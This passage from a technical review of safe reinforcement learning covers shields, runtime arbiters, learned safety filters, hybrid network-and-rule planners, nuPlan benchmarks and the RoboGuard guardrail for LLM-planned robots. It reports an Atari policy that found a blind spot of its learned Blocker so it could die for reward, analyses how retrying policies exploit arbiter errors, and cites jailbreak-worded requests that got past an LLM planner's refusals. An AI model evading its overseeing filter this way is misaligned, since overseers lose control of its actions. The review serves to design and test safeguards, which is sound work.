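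The SAC policies that Haroon and colleagues trained on the three main tasks never triggered the arbiter in tests, so switching it off in those conditions would have made no difference. This fits the earlier evidence that large penalties discourage dependence on the arbiter.

New software also makes such experiments easier to run. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a library that computes shields and connects them to standard training programs in a few lines of code. It offers both pre-shields and post-shields, but when a post-shield corrects an action, it may bias what the policy learns.

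Pre-shields were tested on two small grid puzzles, with five training runs for each setting. In one puzzle, the policy had to cross slippery ground next to lava. The shielded policies quickly earned a high reward with few accidents, while the unshielded ones earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In the other puzzle, the policy had to avoid a patrolling opponent, which the unshielded policies never learned to do well.

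Neither test measures how a shielded policy behaves after someone removes the shield. A policy trained with a pre-shield never tries the blocked actions, so it has no experience of their consequences. The software also has to list every state of its model, which currently limits it to small problems.

### When dependence does harm

If the arbiter never fails, depending on it is harmless and may come with better performance. In the two-dimensional docking task with predictive switching, the unpenalised policies docked in 92% of tests with the arbiter on, compared with 73% for the penalised ones. With the arbiter off, the penalised policies docked in 46% of tests, compared with 34% for the unpenalised ones. If the arbiter were unavailable for a fraction *p* of missions, the unpenalised policies would dock more often overall as long as *p* was below about 61%.

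That calculation treats every failed docking as equally bad, but a crash is much worse than a missed docking. For safety, how often the policy needs the arbiter matters more. Suppose an arbiter fails on one trip in 1,000, independently of the policy. If the policy needs an override on every trip, the arbiter is the only layer of protection, and there will be an accident on about one trip in 1,000. If the policy needs an override on only 1% of trips, it provides a second layer, and there will be an accident on about one trip in 100,000.

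In practice, the policy and the arbiter may not fail independently. An icy road can make the policy's command dangerous and the arbiter's model of the brakes wrong. Most of these experiments can't show how often this happens, because they are small simulations in which the arbiter's model is correct or nearly so.

The exceptions suggest that it matters. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies for the real drone, they added noise and varied the simulated drone's behaviour. Even with the filter on, the policies broke constraints in 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, compared with 0.2% in the paper's simpler simulation. For the real flights, the researchers also set the filter's allowance for model error well below the largest measured error, because that maximum came from outliers.

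Haroon and colleagues tested their policies on machines that were 30% lighter or heavier than in the model. The cart-pole policy needed an override in 0.04% of steps with the normal mass and 13.9% with the lighter mass. The arbiter still kept every run safe, but testing the policy without it at the normal mass would have made the policy look as if it barely depended on the arbiter.

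## Experiments in which the arbiter is itself learned

Engineers can't always compute a safe set, sometimes because there are too many states. The shield for the water tank had to cover 602 states, but a humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 variables (an angle and a speed for each joint), and ten values for each would give 10⁵⁸ states. Sometimes the rule exists only as human judgement, as when a driving instructor can see that a learner is about to do something unacceptable but can't write down a rule that covers every such case.

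Engineers can train a network to do some or all of the arbiter's work. Waymo's cars, for instance, have an AI-based validation layer. The safety proofs for vetoes and projection require an arbiter that never approves an unsafe action, and nobody can guarantee that a trained network will meet this requirement.

### A filter trained on human decisions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train policies on Atari games without a single catastrophe. In *Road Runner*, the player controls a bird that eats birdseed for points while a coyote chases it. The team counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. The bird can easily avoid such deaths by running away.

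For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched a slowed-down version of the game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The policy received a penalty each time. The team then trained an image-recognition network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions, and set its threshold to block doubtful actions as well. The Blocker supervised the rest of the training at full speed.

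Dying can raise the score in this game, because a bird that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where the policy scored more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, they became almost as frequent as with a policy that had no oversight. The policy had learned to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The bird looks different in that position from anywhere else, which is probably why the Blocker failed to intervene. The policy was penalized only when it was blocked, so it received no penalty for these deaths.

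The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. At the new rate, the bird still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. Policies had also found different ways past an even earlier version of the Blocker, so there is little reason to think the corner was the last gap.

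The method worked better when the rule was simple. In *Pong*, the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. The Blocker stopped every attempt to go there, even by a policy the team had previously rewarded for going there. But the Blocker was still needed after the policy had mastered the game, because the policy tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the team froze the network and always used its top-ranked action. Saunders and colleagues attribute these attempts to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which further training overwrites what a network had learned.

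Human labels also take a long time to collect, especially when the policy is already safe. For *Pong*, the researcher needed 0.8 seconds per frame and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. Once a policy has learned to avoid the zone, it attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

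### Training through a learned filter

*FAITH* (2026), the humanoid study by Zhang and colleagues, replaces human labels with a measure of harm. In their main tasks, harm is how far any part of the robot's body reaches into a protected area, such as the space around a person. A network called the *safety critic* estimates the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action *a* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Ideally, its estimates satisfy

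Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min Q(s′, a′)},

where h(s) is the harm in the present state, s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over all next actions a′. An action counts as safe if Q is zero or less. A second network, the backup actor, proposes the least harmful action. A third is the filter itself, which turns the policy's proposal into the action that the robot carries out.

The team trained the filter to keep its corrections small and to avoid predicted harm, with a much larger weight on harm. The filter can therefore choose an action even when none is safe, a case in which ordinary projection has no solution.

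In simulation, an ordinary walking policy stayed out of the protected areas in 80.4% of 4,096 runs. FAITH did so in 99.95%, failing about twice, and kept 97% of the ordinary policy's return. A hand-designed filter that modelled only the movement of the robot's base was equally safe at one setting, but its return was about 8% lower. At another setting, it nearly matched FAITH's return but failed about 12 times.

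The team also pushed the robot at the start of each run. The ordinary policy then stayed out of the protected areas in 21.5% of runs, the best hand-designed filter in 84.5% and FAITH in 85.5%. FAITH's robot had learned to fall away from the protected area when it couldn't keep its balance, and the study did not count a fall as a failure. The learned filter did only slightly better than the hand-designed one in both tasks, and its main advantage is that nobody had to write a model of the robot's motion.

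Two smaller tasks show what training through the filter contributes. In one, a mass moves along a line between two limits, and the reward is highest outside them. In the other, a simulated car drives in circles. The table shows the average return and the percentage of safe runs.

| Version | Mass on a line | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.6, 100% | 19.2, 100% |
| Policy's training ignores the filter | −230.5, 97.5% | 9.0, 98.4% |
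| New policy trained through the finished filter | −221.1, 99.98% | 18.5, 100% |
| Filter trained without runs by the backup actor | −221.6, 83.9% | 18.2, 97.7% |

Ignoring the filter during training halved the car's return. It also made the system slightly less safe, perhaps because the policy proposed more unsafe actions and filled the filter's training data with them. The third row shows that a filter can work for a policy other than the one it was trained with. Both policies had the same task, though, so they probably visited similar states.

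These results depend on careful tuning. With a quarter of the usual weight on harm, only 0.01% of runs with the mass were safe. The team trained each version three times and kept the safest of three late checkpoints from each training run, which somewhat inflates all the safety figures. They also ran the controller on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, but collected no statistics.

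### Robots that play against an opponent

A test of a learned filter is harder when another robot is trying to cause failures. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses a game in which two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The paper calls a policy *exploitable* if an opponent can beat it by targeting its weaknesses. The term does not refer to a policy exploiting its own arbiter.

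Its main theorem extends the perfect-filter theorem of Oh and colleagues to two players. Suppose both robots have perfect filters, which keep them safe whatever the opponent does, and neither can improve its result in the filtered game by changing its policy. Then neither can improve its result in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The proof relies on a perfect filter leaving safe actions unchanged. If a robot could gain from another safe policy in the original game, it could propose the same actions in the filtered game and gain there too, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem does not cover opponents that are willing to break the rules.

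To approximate a perfect filter, the researchers trained a safety critic and a fallback policy against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game policies with this filter on, and kept it on after training.

In simulation, the method's policies won 76.5% of games in a tournament among nine methods, and the next best method won 56.0%. Against its strongest opponent, the method's loss rate was 11 percentage points higher than its win rate. For the other methods, this gap was 54 to 75 points.

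Four of the competing methods trained their policies without the filter and added the same filter afterwards. Adding it raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22 points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, the filter did more harm, cutting the best competing method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The drone policies of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also performed worse when a filter was added only after training.

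The new method still had a safety violation in 10% of games in the first version and 12% in the second. A perfect filter would have prevented all of them, so the theorem does not apply to these results. Either the learned filter was well short of perfect, or no perfect filter is possible in this game because a reckless opponent can force a collision.

A real robot also played against a person, with ten rounds in each role. It scored in seven rounds as attacker and defended successfully in seven as defender, with two safety violations as attacker and one as defender. The best competing method succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender. Ten rounds per role are too few to distinguish the two methods reliably.

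### Shields that learn their model

Computing a shield for a machine with a manageable number of states requires a model of the machine but not a neural network. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. During training, its program counts the outcomes, estimates a range for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

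Suppose an action's estimated risk of failure is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A pessimistic shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. One method for estimating the ranges guarantees with, say, 90% confidence that they all contain the true probabilities. It needs a lot of data, so the team mostly used another method that learns faster but has no such guarantee.

A pessimistic shield can block an action because it is risky or because there is too little data on it. The policy can't collect that data if it never tries the action, so the team let it ignore the shield in 5% of training steps and choose at random from all actions. Without this, the policies missed better routes in two of the five test environments. However, it means the shield doesn't fully protect the machine during training, and that protection is one of the main reasons for having a shield.

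One environment offers a safe road and a risky road with a higher reward. Without a shield, policies took the risky road, earned an average reward of 9.57 and had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode. With the learned shield, they took the safe road and earned 5.12. The shield had to look at least 100 steps ahead to keep them on the safe road. With 75 or fewer, it let them take the risky one.

In another environment, where visiting checkpoints near a gravity well earns a reward, the chance of an unsafe episode was 99.2% without a shield and about 4% with the learned one. A shield computed from the true probabilities was about equally safe but allowed a much higher reward (19.9 compared with 8.3), because it didn't have the learned shield's uncertainty about those probabilities.

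The aircraft environment shows how a policy can distort the arbiter that learns alongside it. The program collected most of its data on routes that the policy already used, so its estimates for those routes had the narrowest ranges, which made them look safer than untried routes. The pessimistic shield then kept the policy on an imperfect route. The shield's target was for at most 5% of episodes to be unsafe, but about 8% were unsafe with the final policy. When no action met the target, the shield allowed the least risky ones.

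### Learning when to hand over control

An arbiter can also be a policy whose only action is switching. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained one for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. At each step, the arbiter either lets the autopilot continue or stops the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission. The penalty is 1 for leaving the box and a smaller amount, α, for opening the parachute. A higher α makes the arbiter less likely to intervene.

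Ordinary exploration fails here because opening the parachute is irreversible. If the arbiter acted at random in 1% of steps and chose the parachute half of those times, it would open it in 99% of 1,000-step flights. In the team's first attempts, the parachute opened in every episode, so the arbiter never learned the value of completing a mission. They solved this by starting from flights controlled by a simple rule that opened the parachute within a fixed distance of the edge.

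Without any arbiter, wind blew the drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights. The trained arbiter balanced staying inside against opening the parachute better than the distance rule did at any setting. It could use the drone's velocity and the wind, while the rule treated a drone flying towards the edge the same as one flying away from it. Lazarus and colleagues also used a weighted sum of nine quantities instead of a neural network, so that engineers could verify the arbiter. They tested it on only one simple mission.

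Later designs give the learned arbiter other kinds of choices. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) trains a network to output a number between 0 and 1 that sets how to blend the commands of a path follower and an obstacle avoider. Blending two safe commands can still produce one that causes a collision with the obstacle. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) trains a supervisor to decide when a learned controller is in unfamiliar conditions and a fallback should take over.

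*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the more general problem of when an agent should ask an expert to take control. The agent can't practise with the expert during training and then has to cope with changed surroundings, which is closer to real use than training and testing an arbiter in the same simulator.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

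Tests can still support a statistical claim about a learned arbiter. FAITH had about two failures in 4,096 walking runs. If these runs are a fair sample of the conditions in use, the true failure rate is below roughly 0.15% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the policy and filter that were tested together. Further training may lead the policy to visit different states, and the old runs would then no longer be a fair sample.

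Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how quickly a guarantee can weaken even without further training. Suppose a policy proposes only unsafe actions, and the arbiter wrongly approves each with probability 5%. If the policy can retry after each rejection and the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action is approved is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, within ten tries and 92% within 50. Retrying does no harm if the arbiter makes the same judgement every time, but a bound on the error for each proposal doesn't rule out independent errors.

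Reinforcement learning is worse than blind retrying, because the policy repeats whatever got through and paid well, as the *Road Runner* policy did.

Wan and colleagues prove that a different kind of bound survives any change of policy. Instead of limiting the error for each proposal, engineers limit the probability that the arbiter's whole list of permitted actions contains even one unsafe action. If this probability is at most αₜ at step *t*, and the safety argument for the fallback fails with probability at most η, then the chance of a violation is at most

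α₁ + α₂ + … + η.

This holds for every policy, including one that is hostile or swapped in halfway through, provided that the policy can act only through the arbiter and that each αₜ holds for every history any policy could produce. The second condition is the difficult one, and testing a network on the states that one policy visited can't establish it.

Training can't help the arbiter if the sensors can't distinguish two situations that require different actions. If an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, an arbiter that permits it 90% of the time in the first will also permit it 90% of the time in the second. A second theorem by Wan and colleagues extends this to situations that the sensors can only partly distinguish.

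The training data may also miss the actions that matter most. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes safety critics trained only on the actions of a cautious safety policy. In its example, that policy might never grasp a bag, so the data include hardly any examples of a robot dragging a bag along a table, even though the critic has to judge such actions in use. FAITH's results show the opposite gap, since its filter got worse when the training data left out the backup actor's runs. A critic apparently needs training data that cover both the safety policy's actions and the actions it has to judge in use.

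### Retraining, adversaries and hand-written checks

The obvious reply is to keep retraining the arbiter as the policy changes. This worked for *Road Runner*, but only after the policy had found the gap and died there many times. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to retrain before the damage is done. Each round has three steps:

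1. Several networks learn a model of the machine from the data so far. Where their predictions disagree, the model counts as uncertain.
2. A filter learns, entirely inside this model, to avoid both failures and uncertain states.
3. The policy trains with the filter on and collects new data, which makes the model reliable in more states.

The next filter can then be less restrictive. The experiments used a cart that had to balance a pole while reaching a goal near its limits, and a simulated two-legged walker. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and at most one per training run on the cart. These counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting the data the method starts from. On the walker, the filter's region grew more slowly and performance stagnated. The method also relies on the networks disagreeing wherever they are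 wrong, which is not guaranteed.

The safe set can also be defined so that it depends less on the task policy. The earlier Recovery RL method learns its safe set from the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy. *RECREG* (2026) trains both policies at once but defines the set by the backup policy alone, so changes in the task policy don't directly move the boundary. The set expands as the backup policy improves. The critic still learns from whatever states the machine visits, so the data problem remains.

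Adversarial training deliberately searches for a filter's weaknesses. The robots in the touchdown game had filters trained against an adversary, and they coped reasonably well with a person whose tactics were new to them. But that adversary played the opponent, so the training did not test the filters against a task policy that exploits actions the critic wrongly rates as safe, which is how the Blocker was defeated. An adversary can also miss weaknesses. The filter that held up against a hostile policy was for *Pong*, which had one simple rule, while *Road Runner* had many ways for the agent to die.

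The third response is to put a hand-written check after all the learned components. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats this check as a separate layer that decides which commands the machine may execute, whatever plan the learned components have chosen. Engineers should report the layer's safe set, its maximum delay and the sensors it depends on. The sensors matter because a check that relies on the same faulty camera as the policy may make the same mistake.

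Haroon and colleagues use a one-step prediction as their arbiter, which is simple enough to serve as such a check. Its tilt limit is below the angle at which the backup would need more force than the motors can deliver.

A check can also include a learned part without depending on the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned model of the machine's motion, and an estimate of that model's uncertainty, with a fixed linear backup controller that has a known safe set. The safety proof relies on the backup controller and the uncertainty estimate, so it still holds when the policy changes.

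Both designs require a backup and a known region where it works, which engineers lacked for the humanoid. A partial check may still be possible, such as a one-line rule that limits a walking robot's speed near people, even though nobody can list every state from which it will fall onto someone. The learned filter would still have to prevent some accidents, but no error in it could make the robot command a speed above that limit.

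## Experiments on controllers that combine networks and rules

Most of the arbiters in these experiments only evaluate or correct what a learned policy proposes. In other systems the rules also propose actions, so the arbiter must choose between two complete proposals or combine them. Evidence on these systems comes mostly from games, simulated traffic and planning puzzles, and few of the systems come with any proof.

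### Training a network and a set of rules together

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combined a network and a set of logical rules into one player of Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, for instance, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo from monkeys that throw coconuts. The route is easy to write down as rules, but dodging a coconut or lining up a punch takes fine timing, which networks learn better. At each moment:

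1. The network reads the last few screen images and gives each action a probability.
2. The rules read a list of the objects in the game, with their positions, and also give each action a probability.
3. A blending function gives the network a weight β between 0 and 1, and the rules get 1 − β.
4. The player picks an action at random, using the weighted average of the two sets of probabilities.

The rules work with degrees of truth. One rule is to go up if the player is on a ladder and on the same floor as the ladder. If the first condition is true to degree 0.3 and the second to degree 0.9, going up gets a value of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If it is also true to degree 0.8 that the ladder is to the right, going right gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If no other actions were available, the program would turn these values into probabilities of 0.39 for going up and 0.61 for going right.

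Suppose a monkey is close, β is 0.8, the network gives punching a probability of 0.9, and the rules give it zero. The player then punches with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules from short instructions. The instructions for blending were to use the network if a monkey or coconut is close and the rules if nothing is around. The team deliberately omitted punching, shooting and jumping over barrels from the instructions, so the network had to learn them. Training then adjusted the network, the weights of the rules and the blending function together.

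Joint training carries the risk that one policy improves first and takes all the weight, after which the other learns almost nothing. To prevent this, the training program adds a small bonus proportional to

−β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β).

The entropy of the blending weights is 0.69 when the two policies have equal weight, 0.33 when one has 90% of it, and zero when one has all of it. The type of blending function also matters. When Shindo and colleagues replaced the blending rules with a network, the network put more weight on one policy, and the average return fell by about half in both games tested.

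The table shows the average game scores. The scores for the network alone come from a PPO policy, and those for the rules alone come from NUDGE, an earlier system run with the same rules as BlendRL.

| Game | Network alone | Rules alone | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| *Seaquest* | 837 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| *Donkey Kong* | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

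In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the network alone learned to shoot sharks but never to surface for oxygen. BlendRL used its rules to collect divers and surface, and its network to aim. The gains are large, but PPO was a weak baseline here. DQN, an older learning method, scored about 2,700 to 2,800 in both *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*. The comparison with human scores is rough for *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong* because the team made both games repeat their first stage.

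Shindo and colleagues then tested the trained players in modified games. They removed the enemies from *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* and the barrels from *Donkey Kong*, and in one version of *Kangaroo* they moved the ladders. The network alone scored nothing in any of the three games, while BlendRL averaged returns of 187, 113 and 263 (on a different scale from the table), though its results varied widely between runs. The test shows that the rules kept the player working towards the goal, but not how it would cope with a new danger, because removing enemies makes a game safer.

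The method does not guarantee safety. The blending function learns which policy earns more reward in a situation, and the controller may still take any action to which either policy gives a nonzero probability.

### Rules for the first two seconds

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Hybrid, a planner that divides the work by time instead. It was built for nuPlan, which tests planners in two ways. In the driving test, the planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds and earns up to 100 points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. In the forecasting test, it only predicts where the recorded human driver went over the next eight seconds.

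Planners that did well in one test did badly in the other. A rule-based planner may choose a different lane from the human driver, which is fine for driving but makes the forecast inaccurate. The team's simple network, PDM-Open, forecasts well, but when it controls the car, its small errors accumulate until the car leaves the road.

PDM-Hybrid therefore starts from the path proposed by the rule-based PDM-Closed. It keeps the first two seconds unchanged and adds a network's correction to every later point:

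position(t) = rule-based position(t) + correction(t), where the correction is zero up to t = 2 s.

The table gives the 2023 scores, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

| Planner | Forecasting | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Open (network) | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, corrected from the start | 87 | 58 |

An early version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but the hybrid drives no better than its rule-based planner alone. The simulator's steering software uses only the first two seconds of each plan, and the planner makes a new plan before the rest matters, so the network never affects how the car moves. Dauner and colleagues say that the hybrid carries out the same manoeuvres as the rule-based planner. The last row shows the results when the network does control the steering.

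This is about as strict as arbitration can be. The car is exactly as safe as it would be under PDM-Closed, whatever the network proposes, as long as no downstream component uses the plan beyond two seconds. However, nobody has proved how safe PDM-Closed is.

### Learned and hybrid planners on nuPlan in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, the best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 72 in reactive traffic, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old, scored 77. Learned planners have improved a lot since then. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive imitate recorded human driving. CaRL uses reinforcement learning, and GIGAFLOW uses *self-play*, in which copies of a policy learn by driving among one another. The scores below are for Val14, the set of nuPlan scenarios used to test *Mosaic*, again with reactive traffic.

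| Planner | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation and rules | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | Imitation and rules | 93.0 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 |
| *Mosaic* | Two planners and a verifier | 94.2 |

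Adding rules to a network trained by imitation improved its results by about eight to ten points. A policy trained by self-play did nearly as well without rules, perhaps because crashing many times in training gave it practice at recovering from its own errors. Recordings of good drivers rarely include such recoveries.

Later self-play results support the same conclusion. *TerraZero* (2026) reports a higher score than the 92.96 of the best hybrid in its comparison. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 94.19 on Val14 for a self-play policy that reads exact positions and maps, which is level with *Mosaic*. On interPlan, a harder set of unusual situations, the same policy scored 70.87 and *Mosaic* scored 54.10, though the self-play policy had trained on the benchmark's own maps, which may have helped. Imitation has also partly caught up. *MDG* (2025) describes a learned planner that scores only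 slightly below planners with rule-based scoring.

By 2026, a planner no longer needs rules to do well on nuPlan. Rule-based planners have improved too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a rule-based planner that can change its route while driving clearly beat both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, a textbook method that samples smooth paths along the route scored 90.4 on Val14 and beat PDM-Closed by 79.3 to 75.2 on a harder set.

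There is still a case for having two planners. Le Large and colleagues found that *Mosaic* beat both of its planners in eight of the 14 Val14 scenario types and matched the better one in two more. In the other four, it scored up to 2.4 points below the better planner because it sometimes switched to the weaker proposal. In ten interPlan scenarios with crashed cars on the road, each planner alone scored zero and *Mosaic* scored 29.8, though a few successes could account for that difference in such a small sample.

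### Language models that propose plans

Some robots now get their plans from a language model, which outputs a list of commands such as "go to region 2". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) checked such plans against safety constraints written in temporal logic. According to Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, earlier methods of this kind usually needed people to list the constraints for each place by hand. Their own system, RoboGuard, writes them automatically:

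1. The robot's software keeps a map of regions and objects, and updates it as the robot explores.
2. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, receives the map and three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. It turns these into temporal-logic rules for that particular place, such as G ¬goto(region 2), meaning "never go to region 2".
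3. A program converts the rules into an automaton, which steps from state to state as the program feeds it the plan's commands.
4. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise the program replaces it with a plan that follows the rules.

The first language model proposes a plan, and the automaton determines the final one. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the rules from step 2, whatever the first model proposed, but they do not prove that those rules are the right ones.

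RoboGuard was tested with 70 requests for harmful behaviour, each in three simulated settings. When the requests were worded to get past the planner's own refusals, the planner alone produced an unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials. With RoboGuard, the rate was 2.3%, and 5.2% in the hardest test condition. The robot completed every safe task with or without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

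The automaton enforces whatever rules it receives, so the remaining failures came from the second language model, which sometimes missed a rule, for example when the rule depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of harmful requests succeeded when this model reasoned step by step before writing the rules, and 12.8% when it did not.

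*LOOP* (Virwani and Suryawanshi, 2025) leaves the planning to the symbolic component. A language model translates a task into PDDL, a formal language that lists the objects, the goal, and each action's preconditions and effects. A classical planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Unlike LLM+P, an earlier method that translates the task only once, LOOP sends the planner's errors back to the language model, which revises the description and tries again. Other language-model agents vote on the result, and the system stores what worked for later tasks.

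Across six standard planning domains, LOOP solved 85.8% of problems, LLM+P 55.0%, and a language model without a planner 19.2%. Most of LOOP's lead over LLM+P came from three domains. In one of them, where robots paint floor tiles, LOOP solved 80% of problems and LLM+P solved none. LLM+P did slightly better in two others. With only six domains, the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.078). LOOP also took an average of 215 seconds, nearly five times as long as classical planning, so it could plan work in advance, such as a warehouse shift, but is too slow for split-second decisions such as when to swerve.

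A classical planner guarantees that its plan works in the world the PDDL file describes, but the plan can still fail if that description is wrong. In LOOP's example, the task is to rearrange a tower of six blocks, and the printed "optimal" plan starts by lifting block A off D and then D off B, without putting A down. The second step is impossible in the standard version of this puzzle, where the hand holds one block at a time. Either the example contains a misprint or the generated description left that rule out.

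Some work uses rules to train the network instead of to check its actions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), a vision-language model learns to drive from examples produced by rule-based planners. The method picks the best planner for each of 59 scenario families and keeps an example only if the simulated drive ended without the car colliding or leaving the road. PDM-Closed worked best at most junctions, while other planners did better around stationary obstacles or in slow traffic. Used this way, the rules improve the training data but cannot block a bad action on the road.

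### When the symbols are wrong

All of these rules apply to a description of the scene, which may be a list of objects, a map or a PDDL file. In most real machines a learned component produces that description, and this is the specific weakness of controllers that combine networks and rules. If the component leaves a cyclist off the list, a rule against driving into cyclists has no effect.

Shindo and colleagues measured the effect in their games by hiding objects from BlendRL's list at random, each with a probability of 10% to 50%. Performance fell significantly. If a monkey is missing from the list, the blending function may treat the area as clear and shift most of the weight from the network to the rules, which don't cover monkeys. The monkey still appears in the screen images the network receives, but the network now has little influence on the action. An error in the symbols can therefore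 also weaken the part of the controller that could have compensated for it.

RoboGuard has the same limitation, and Ravichandran and colleagues state that it needs an accurate world model. In one test on the real robot, they asked it to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so the robot had no rule to break and could explore freely. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a rule to protect them and blocked the plan. This behaviour is reasonable, but the protection started only when the mapping software detected the person.

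Among driving studies, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* comes closest to separating planning errors from errors in the symbols the planner receives. UniAD is an end-to-end driving model that also outputs the objects it has detected, forecasts of their motion, and the drivable area. The study kept these outputs, replaced only the learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn, and ran them all in a photorealistic simulator. Nine of the 16 drove better than the learned planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

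UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same description of the scene, so the learned planner caused those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Those crashes could be due to the description or to planning, and finding out which would require runs where the planners are given the true positions of the cars.

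The textbook planner hit 13 of 80 stationary cars, compared with 31 for the learned planner. It did no better against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD did not forecast the turn. It also left the route more often at turnings, where the predicted road area often lacked the branch it needed.

An arbiter can't catch such errors by comparing two proposals based on the same description. Zheng and colleagues argue that perception software should pass on its uncertainty, the evidence for each object and the conditions under which it is reliable, and should report "unknown" when it can't determine the answer. An arbiter could then slow the car down when the description is uncertain. This doesn't help when the software misses a cyclist but reports high confidence.

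### What a higher score shows about safety

nuPlan leaves this problem out, since it gives every planner the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. Its scores can show that one planner makes better use of perfect information than another, which is useful to know. They are a poor measure of safety even within the simulator.

In the *Mosaic* experiments, the two planners without the verifier scored 92.8 and caused 40 at-fault collisions, while the rule-based planner with the verifier scored 92.4 and caused 17. Anyone choosing by score would have picked the less safe system, because its progress and comfort made up for the collisions. In their original form, with built-in checks that worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard, *Mosaic*'s planners had each caused 25 at-fault collisions.

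Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between score and driving quality. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compared two versions of the planner Plan-R1, one trained by imitation and one trained further with reinforcement learning. The further training improved the nuPlan score and the car's progress but produced higher peaks of jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel as jolts.

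The benchmark also resembles some of the planners it tests. PDM-Closed chooses among its paths with a scoring function much like nuPlan's own, and *Mosaic*'s arbiter uses a similar one. The reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which PDM-Closed extends. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced this traffic with vehicles controlled by a learned model, whose movements were more varied and closer to the recordings. They report that this shows the strengths of learned planners more clearly. Some of the harder test sets are instead biased against PDM-Closed. One consists of scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed did badly in them, and *RAD-LAD* notes that such benchmarks partly reflect that planner's particular limits.

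Finally, the tests are short. Val14's 1,118 scenarios last 15 seconds each, or about 4.7 hours of driving in total. Even if a planner completed all of them without a collision, its true rate in similar traffic could still be as high as one collision every hour and a half, at 95% confidence.

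## Records from aircraft and cars in use

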